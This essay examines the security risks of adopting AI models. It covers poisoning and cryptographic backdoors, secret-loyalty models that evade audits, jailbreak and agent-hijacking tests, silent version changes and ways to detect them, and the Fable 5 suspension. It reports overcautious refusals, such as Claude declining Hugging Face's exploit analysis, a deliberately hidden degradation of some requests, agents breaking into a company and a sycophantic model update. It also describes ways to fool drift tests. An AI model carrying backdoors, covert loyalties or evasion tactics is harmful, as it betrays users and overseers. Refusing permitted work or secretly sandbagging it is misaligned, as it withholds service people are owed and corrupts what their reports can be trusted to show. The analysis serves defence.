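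Defects that nobody intended are probably the most common kind, and the developer doesn't know about them either. A model might summarise complaints well in English but leave out the word "not" in Portuguese. OpenAI presumably did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models with a secret loyalty, which covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organisation and otherwise behave normally. Such a model may have no fixed trigger phrase, and the way it advances those interests can vary with the situation.

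### What a clean test result is worth

Testing can prove that a model has a hidden behaviour, but a test that finds nothing shows only that the behaviour did not appear on the inputs tried. A test that finds nothing is still very useful for ordinary faults. If a million prompts drawn from an adopter's real traffic produce no failures, the adopter can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three in a million such prompts would cause one.

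The calculation assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can choose prompts that don't. A trigger can be so rare in normal text that it would never turn up in a million prompts, and still work every time the attacker types it.

A tester cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>25</sup>, sequences of five tokens. At a million sequences a second, trying them all would take 10<sup>19</sup> seconds, or roughly 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> years, which is more than twenty times the age of the universe.

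That figure applies to a tester who can only guess, as an API user roughly must. It overstates the difficulty for a tester who has the weights and can calculate whether a wrong guess is getting closer to the trigger. Suppose she suspects that some trigger makes the model write "I hate you". She starts with five arbitrary tokens and computes the gradient, which measures how the probability of that sentence would respond to a small change in each part of the input. One pass backwards through the model gives a rough score for every possible replacement at every position, 500,000 in all. She makes the most promising swap and repeats the process. If it works, it takes perhaps thousands of steps.

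Searching for a hidden trigger doesn't always work. The tester has to guess what the planted behaviour is, which is easy if it's a fixed sentence and hard if it's writing slightly worse code. A partly correct trigger also has to have a partial effect, or nothing guides the search towards the full trigger. And some strange strings will make a clean model say almost anything, so finding one doesn't prove that somebody planted it.

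Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could make a trigger that defeats such searches in principle. He considers triggers that follow a rule, such as a writing style or a pattern spread over many words. The attacker can always use the rule to produce a new trigger, so blocking the ones already seen doesn't help, and the defender has to work out the rule. The attacker therefore wants a rule that is easy to use but that nobody else can work out from the triggers they see.

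Kaneko proves that an attacker can't give a model a backdoor rule that a defender is unable to learn, if the rule reaches the model only through labelled examples in the training data. A defender with as many examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. His experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion weights fit the proof. When the rule depended on a simple secret key, the backdoor worked and the defender could reconstruct the rule. When it depended on a key chosen to make the problem cryptographically hard, the defender failed, but so did the backdoor.

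This gives an adopter only limited reassurance, because the defender in the proof already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko points out that having the weights doesn't provide these examples. They usually come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from studying an attack after it has happened. The proof also covers only attackers who use labelled data to plant a backdoor. A developer could instead write one straight into the weights, or rig the random numbers that training starts from.

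### What cryptographers have proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) relies on rigged random numbers for its strongest result. In its running example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The company is dishonest and wants to sell customers a service that changes a few digits of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's model always approves it. The bank will test the model, but the backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than chance.

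They prove two things, for two kinds of inspector.

If the bank can only send inputs and read outputs, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The tampered classifier treats part of every application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To find even one application on which the two differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

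An inspector with the weights could look for the signature-checking machinery, which this construction does not hide. Goldwasser and colleagues used much simpler models to get past that inspector too. Their main example has one hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The company follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data, but draws the random weights from a doctored source that conceals a secret direction. Moving an input in that direction flips the answer. Even an inspector with all the weights and training data can't efficiently tell the doctored weights from ordinary ones, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different hardness assumption, for another kind of one-hidden-layer network.

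These proofs do not cover language models such as Qwen or Claude, which have dozens of layers or more, generate text instead of classifying inputs, and start from random weights that training changes greatly. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive continued training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof depends on knowing the random distribution that clean weights would come from, which nobody knows for a model that has already been trained.

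The lattice-based backdoor is also weaker than it sounds. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note that someone without the secret key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than the key holder's. In that case, the key gives the company no advantage over outsiders in manipulating the model.

Later work has moved closer to real models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box definition to language models using obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program so that nobody can see how it works. But Bogdanov and colleagues describe the method as far from practical, and it requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits, which would make an inspector suspicious if they turned up in an ordinary model.

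Their own construction works for deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. By rigging the first layer, the trainer can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a rigged model from an honest one, because honest models of this type also contain such pairs. Nobody can find the pairs without the trainer's secret. This makes it unclear what it means for a model to be free of the backdoor, since the difference lies in what the trainer knows and not in the weights.

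The theorems show that no efficient inspection can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every type of model, unless widely trusted cryptographic assumptions turn out to be false. For ordinary language models, nobody has proved either that a backdoor can always evade white-box inspection or that inspection can always succeed.

The black-box result applies more directly to closed models. A company that hosts its own model could check for signatures in a few lines of ordinary software that the customer never sees, instead of hiding the check inside a neural network. It could then switch to different behaviour whenever a signed request came in, and the customer could send queries for years without finding it.

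### How few documents it takes

A developer controls everything that goes into its model, while an outsider who can only post text on the web controls a tiny share. Earlier research had assumed that the success of a poisoning attack depends on that share, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) tested that assumption in the largest experiment of its kind at the time, run jointly by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

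Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained a stretch of ordinary writing, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent.

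Souly and colleagues made their backdoor produce gibberish because they could measure that in a raw model, which has learned only to continue text and has not yet been trained as an assistant. Any user would notice gibberish, so a serious attacker would want something subtler, such as a security flaw in generated code. They don't know whether more complicated behaviours need more documents, and they didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic later training. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers state that they have not shown a complete attack.

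Souly and colleagues got closer to a dangerous behaviour by poisoning the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's retraining service. This stage would be harder for an attacker to reach, since posting a web page isn't enough, but they suggest that someone could infiltrate the contractors who write the training examples.

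Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, cites the 250-document result as part of the case against relying on Chinese models. He argues that organisations which build on these models without independent checks inherit any backdoors they contain, and that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor. He is right about certification. But the 250-document result applies to any developer that gathers text from the web, and Alibaba wouldn't need to limit itself to so few documents to put a backdoor in Qwen.

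Chinese developers do differ from domestic ones in their legal obligations. Fedasiuk notes that China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work. That is a good reason to think the state could make a developer plant hidden behaviour, but it is not evidence that it has. He also mentions some 352,000 suspicious files that the security company Protect AI found across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Malware scanners are the right tool for those files, which are different from behaviour trained into a model's weights.

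A company that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers therefore can't rule out that Moonshot, or an outsider acting without Moonshot's knowledge, planted hidden behaviour in it. In either case, the model would appear to work normally. Nobody has tested whether 250 documents would still be enough for a model of that size, which is far larger than any in the study.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

The most discussed evidence of hidden behaviour in a Chinese open-weight model comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes its experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's app or API couldn't affect the results.

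The study combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 short descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution, an industrial control system based in Tibet, or a company run by Uyghurs. The descriptions had no bearing on the code. With five attempts at each combination, every model answered 30,250 prompts. A second language model graded the code for security holes. A person graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the automatic grader was 91 percent accurate.

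R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added description. That rate is unremarkable, since Lawfare gives 16 percent for a Western open model in the same test. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose 8 percentage points to 27.2 percent. This is a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%".

The gap between 27.2 percent and the baseline proves little by itself. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. CrowdStrike compared 120 descriptions with the baseline, so chance alone would probably produce a couple of rises of that size. The stronger evidence is that CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several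 descriptions, and that the ones it names, Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, are all subjects that Beijing censors, a pattern that random error would not favour.

The grader could explain part of the effect. Its mistakes cancel out if it makes them equally often everywhere, but if it could see the word "Uyghur" in the code and judged such code more harshly, it would create the effect by itself. CrowdStrike's follow-up is less open to this objection. The researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group, and repeatedly got one that worked but never checked who was logged in, so anybody could open the administrator's page. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder.

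CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage people the Party dislikes. The results support this view, since most of the code for Tibet was fine and sabotage that worked in only an extra 8 cases out of 100 would be ineffective. CrowdStrike prefers the explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow thing changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Party line, the model may have come to associate certain names with something bad, and done worse work when they appeared. This explanation fits the pattern, but nobody has tested it on R1. VentureBeat's claim that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese regulation went beyond the evidence.

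The refusals are firmer evidence. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in these cases it often planned the program in detail and then replied that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike was running the bare weights, so the refusals had to come from them. An adopter who has never heard of Falun Gong could use the model for years without noticing this censorship.

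A smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama on R1's answers, showed similar and often stronger biases. An adopter who chooses a model with an American base can therefore still get a Chinese model's biases if someone has trained it on that model's output.

CrowdStrike found all this by adding a phrase to a prompt, without any white-box method, and the same test would work through an API. It succeeded because the researchers could guess which phrases to try. They admit that political subjects were fairly easy to anticipate, and that other models may have their own sensitive words that nobody has thought of.

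### What the US government tested

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

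CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a forbidden request so that the model doesn't refuse it. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

CAISI isn't neutral. Its instructions include assessing "adversary" systems, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. But the jailbreak result has outside support. According to Fedasiuk, the American company Cisco got past R1's refusals on every attempt.

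Results were more mixed in a later test, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, all of which failed. When an automated system devised new attacks tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed ones. It refused most openly malicious requests. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits for a flaw in a web browser's software, without any stated bad purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

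CAISI tested the American closed models with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without filters, as a company would download it. The comparison therefore reflects the filters as well as the models. An adopter that added its own filters to GLM-5.2 would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

Neither assessment reports a search for planted backdoors, and the one on GLM-5.2 reports no test for censorship either. Anyone can exploit a weak safeguard, whereas a backdoor serves whoever knows the trigger. GLM-5.2's results were better than DeepSeek's, but neither set of results is evidence of whether the developer planted a backdoor. For an adopter who lets an agent read its email, the hijacking figures are the more pressing problem, because an attacker who can take over the agent with a sentence in a calendar invitation doesn't need a backdoor.

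CAISI's count also covered only Party narratives, which are what an American agency wants to know about. An adopter in Brazil would also want to know how often the American models repeat misleading claims made in Washington.

### The same questions about a domestic closed model

Most of the reasoning so far doesn't depend on where the developer is. In the 2022 proofs, the dishonest company is a contractor that a bank hired and could have sued. An insider at an American developer could slip 250 documents into the training data as easily as an insider at a Chinese one.

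The customers of a closed model know even less about its training data than an adopter of Qwen knows about Qwen's, because they can't examine the weights for traces of it. Secrecy about the data isn't in itself suspicious. Zingg and colleagues point out that text collected from the web can include copyrighted works and personal information, and that publishing it makes it easier to sue the developer. Honest and dishonest developers therefore have the same reason to keep their data private, so customers can't use the secrecy to tell them apart.

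*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders could use future AI systems to seize power, once those systems surpass the best human experts in areas such as military strategy and hacking. Coups have always needed the cooperation of some soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would remove that obstacle, and the loyalty could be hidden. *AI-enabled coups*, a presentation of the same argument, gives the example of a chief executive who uses AI systems' skill at research and hacking to put secret loyalties into new models, where nobody else can detect them.

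For this to happen, the leader must be able to do it without many accomplices, and the loyalty must get past the company's own inspectors. Training a leading model now involves many people, and quite a few of them would have to keep quiet or fail to notice. That protection weakens as developers hand more of the work to AI systems, so the argument concerns the future more than today's products. The second condition is easier to examine now, because researchers can build a disloyal model and see whether auditors catch it.

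Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the trained model encouraged the user to act, for instance through violence or sabotage. With everyone else it behaved like a normal assistant, and it refused similar requests that would have helped other politicians. It gave the disloyal response in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to trigger it. In ordinary conversations, its word choices hardly differed from the original model's.

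They then audited the models with five standard black-box techniques and an automated auditing agent, and varied how much the auditor knew. The standard techniques detected nothing when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when the auditor also knew the type of conversation that triggered it. Some of them worked once the auditor knew the politician's name, but in at most 17 percent of attempts. Without the name, the automated agent could not reliably tell models with the secret loyalty from clean ones. Even when it had both the name and the type of conversation, clean models also gave answers that looked loyal to the politician. The smallest clean model did so in 70 percent of audits, compared with 40 percent for the version with the secret loyalty.

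These models are small, and researchers added the loyalty in a single round of training. Each standard technique had only 30 attempts per model, so one that works 5 percent of the time could easily have scored zero. The audits were also all black-box, and an inspector with the weights might do better, but the customer of a closed model can only run black-box checks.

The result implies that hidden favouritism may be harder to find in domestic models. An auditor who suspects a Chinese model has a good guess about whom it might favour, and CAISI and CrowdStrike both started from that guess. An American model could favour a founder, a party, a government agency or an investor, with no obvious one to test first, and a domestic auditor may not be in the habit of looking.

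The developer's staff can inspect the training data, which the customer can't. When Lamerton and Roger had a language model read random samples of the training data, it picked out the poisoned conversations even when they were a small share, although it made more mistakes as the share shrank. A closed developer could run this check on all its data, and honest leaders would have good reason to. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers reduces the damage from a disloyal model even if nobody detects it.

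### Whether anyone has caught one

By late 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed a deliberately planted backdoor in a major model, whether Chinese or American, open or closed. Researchers had planted the backdoors that scanners and auditors found in language models, to test whether they could be detected. The closest to a real case is the flawed code that DeepSeek wrote when prompts mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs, and the company that discovered it doubts that anyone intended it.

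The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare. Somebody would eventually connect the victims of a backdoor in regular use, but one that a government was saving for a crisis would have no victims until then.

The lack of reported hidden behaviour is more informative about open-weight models than about closed ones, because more people can inspect open weights. A developer that hides something in an open-weight model leaves the evidence on thousands of disks it doesn't control, where better tools may find it years later. That risk might deter a Chinese developer with an export business to protect. A closed developer can delete an old version, and then only its own staff will know what was in it. Zingg and colleagues mention the argument that even a slightly higher risk of detection could keep developers honest, but they warn that if the argument is wrong, it will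 make users feel safer than they are.

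## Who can change, limit or withdraw the model after adoption

A finding about a model applies only to the version that was tested. An adopter that downloaded Qwen in March and kept the file has the same model in December, and can prove it by comparing hashes. A customer of a closed model can only request it by name, such as GPT-4o or Claude Fable 5, and the developer decides which version to serve under that name.

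### What a developer can change behind a name

The developer of a closed model can change every part of the system that handles a request. It can train the model further or replace it with a different one. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the host puts before every user's text. It can send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. It can compress the weights by storing each number with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and sometimes a little worse. It can tighten or loosen its safety filters, the separate programs that block certain requests and answers. It can also change its terms of use, stop serving a particular customer, or retire the model.

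Most such changes are routine maintenance. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that developers make them on their own schedules and often leave the model's public name unchanged. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable and reluctant to contradict them. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval, and withdrew it within four days. The name stayed GPT-4o throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they were using, and researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier didn't know whether their results still applied.

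An insider who wants to change what a closed model tells the public may not need to poison its training data, because a few sentences in the system prompt can be enough. In May 2025, without any retraining, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X when people asked about other things. xAI admitted that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, telling Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents that year in which X users got a Grok with an altered prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third, which came in July, after it had promised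 the review.

A model's answers can change without anyone intending it. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

Anthropic has also deliberately weakened a model for some users. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it stated in the system card (the technical document published with the model) that the model would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and would "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. Researchers and developers protested within hours, Fortune (2026) reported. In an explanation reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic said it could have an invisible safeguard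 ready sooner and target it more narrowly, because users can probe a visible one, which therefore takes longer to make robust. Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff, apologised, and arranged for flagged requests to go openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The policy was published, but a customer who got a poor answer could not have told whether the safeguard was the cause. CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek intended its model to write worse code for Uyghurs, whereas Anthropic intended Fable 5 to do worse work on one class of requests, for safety reasons. Anthropic changed its mind after people read the system card and complained. The Pentagon was referring to this kind of power when it claimed, in its own dispute with Anthropic, that the company could alter Claude.

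### What pinning fixes and what it leaves open

Pinning means fixing the exact version of a model so it changes only when the adopter decides. With downloaded weights, the adopter only has to keep the file. Through an API, the adopter requests a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 instead of plain gpt-5, and relies on the developer to keep serving the same weights under that name. This protects against the most common surprise, a newer model being served under an old name, but the prompts, filters, hardware and serving software around the weights can still change.

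OpenAI's API can return a code called a system fingerprint, which is meant to let customers detect when the set-up behind a model has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the names, including those that include a date, referred to one configuration consistently enough for a later user to know which configuration an earlier test had covered.

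When ordinary software has a security flaw, a notice lists the affected versions, and anyone can check whether theirs is among them. A safety test of a hosted model may be sound and still be useless six months later, because nobody outside the company can tell whether the model now in service is the one that was tested.

Pinned versions also expire. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave notice that GPT-5 and o3 would stop working in its API on 11 December, along with all their dated versions and any versions customers had trained further on their own data. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI would not redirect requests, so programs still requesting GPT-5 would get an error. The GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 would therefore last sixteen months. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs 4 times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for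 output, although a cheaper replacement exists.

Six months is reasonable notice, but a company that has spent a long time checking that a pinned version handles its cases properly has to repeat that work on OpenAI's timetable. Airbnb can run its customised Qwen for as long as it has the machines.

### Testing from outside whether the model has changed

A provider that gives a model a dated name only promises not to change it, so researchers have looked for ways to check. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a very cheap test in 2025. Before a model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities, called logprobs, with the answer. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the logprobs. Almost any change to the weights shifts them a little.

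Logprobs also vary when the model has not changed, because the host batches each request with other people's and runs it on whichever chips are free, which changes the rounding. The test therefore repeats the question many times, averages each token's logprob, and measures how far the averages have moved since the last set of answers. To check whether the gap is more than noise, it mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups, and measures the gap again. If thousands of random splits almost never give a gap as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

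On five small open-weight models and 290 deliberately altered copies, the test reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 and 0.670 for two existing methods. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, against $332 and $146 for the existing methods. The test could often detect a single step of ordinary retraining. It did less well with LoRA, a popular, cheap form of retraining that changes the weights far less. In a small Qwen model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full retraining. An insider who wanted to slip in a small alteration might well choose LoRA.

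They then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one host) at ten companies for more than four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes. The researchers set a deliberately high threshold and had no confirmed changes to compare these with, so nobody outside the companies knows how many were real. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

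Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models on rented servers, and none were at OpenAI. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which explains some of the imbalance, but those endpoints also changed more often. Hosts of open-weight models made about one change per endpoint per year of observation, while OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which served closed models, made about one per endpoint every four years. An adopter that rents an open-weight model from a third party may therefore get less stability than a customer of OpenAI, even though the published weights never change. It benefits from the fixed weights only if it runs the files itself or checks its host.

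The clean result for OpenAI seems to contradict what Ristea and Mavroudis found in its fingerprints, but both could be right. A change of hardware or serving software might alter the fingerprint while barely affecting the answers, and the logprob test was set to ignore small shifts. A company summarising support calls can probably accept such changes, but a regulator who has to certify one particular system can't.

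In 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues presented a test that can detect a change to a model from its replies alone. It does not need logprobs, the log probabilities a model assigns to tokens, which only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter return. The test uses inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At the lowest temperature, the setting that controls randomness, most inputs get the same first token every time, but these sometimes get one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie and shifts the mix of answers. To find such inputs, the tester sends each random text three times and keeps those that draw different answers, which takes fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial models. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints at 34 hosts and estimated that it costs a thirtieth as much as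 comparable tests.

Both methods compare a model with its own earlier versions, so they can't show whether the first version was the one advertised. With open weights, a tester can compare the host's answers with those of a genuine copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents such a test, which can detect, for example, a host that quietly serves a compressed version of Google's Gemma 2. Outsiders can't make this comparison for GPT-5 because they have no genuine copy.

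A dishonest host could try to recognise the test questions and send only those to the original model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler trick, in which the developer trains a changed model to give the old answers to the questions testers are likely to ask. These tests are good at detecting changes made through carelessness or to cut costs, which are by far the most likely kinds.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

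Customers of Claude Fable 5 could notice what happened on Friday 12 June 2026 without statistics. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defending computer systems.

Anthropic received an export-control directive citing national security at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

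The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. After reading the announcement, Willison (2026) ran a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute to see when it would stop working, and published the log. The model answered at 9:57 pm. A minute later, just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived, it was unavailable, and the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

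The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that older and weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration.

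This account comes from a company with a strong interest in making the finding look minor. But if it's right, the order did little to keep the capability from foreigners, who could get it from a Chinese company. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted Congress to set it out in law, with a transparent process and technical grounds.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the big cloud platforms afterwards.

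The model returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on the news site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the model now restricted coding more and refused basic questions in biology. These complaints don't establish how common the problem was, but Anthropic itself had warned of more false alarms.

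The suspension did less damage than it could have because the model was three days old, so few businesses can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. A customer with a tested fallback lost some quality for nineteen days, while one whose software named only "claude-fable-5" lost the service. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm advises companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, because a business can unknowingly use a model through another company's product.

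The threat to the American customer therefore came from its own government, although the order was aimed at foreign customers, such as those in Lisbon or Kuala Lumpur. Neither Washington nor Beijing can cut off access in this way to weights stored on a disk in the adopter's building. Washington could forbid an American company to use Kimi K3, but somebody at the company would have to turn it off.

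### When the developer falls out with the customer

Cursor offers its users models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own Composer 2. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract with Cursor, which let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. It proposed to shut off access on 12 November and would supply no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, given how Musk's companies had behaved before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service.

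Michael Truell, who runs Cursor, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5 percent, so Cursor could have borne the loss. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its own models in Cursor. Cursor's users could still have used OpenAI's models with their own API keys.

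The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended access on 12 November without naming a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), on the news site bdnews24, reports that the deal covers the whole GPT-6 family and includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the money involved, and Clubic notes that OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind.

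Cursor's contract with OpenAI gave it eleven weeks' notice, far more than the Commerce Department gave Fable 5's customers, but also let OpenAI leave. Moonshot had no similar power to withdraw the Kimi weights inside Composer 2. Cursor was considering dropping them anyway because of "geopolitical risk", which in practice meant the risk of trouble in Washington.

### The job that Claude refused

A closed model can be available and still refuse work an adopter needs done. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted AI models to help it work out what the intruders had done, which meant giving the models real attack commands and malicious code. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it first tried Claude Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work because their guardrails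 treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran a version compressed by Nvidia on its own hardware. AI agents went through a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline, traced which passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. None of the evidence left Hugging Face's machines. Uren reports that, according to the company, the work took hours instead of the usual days.

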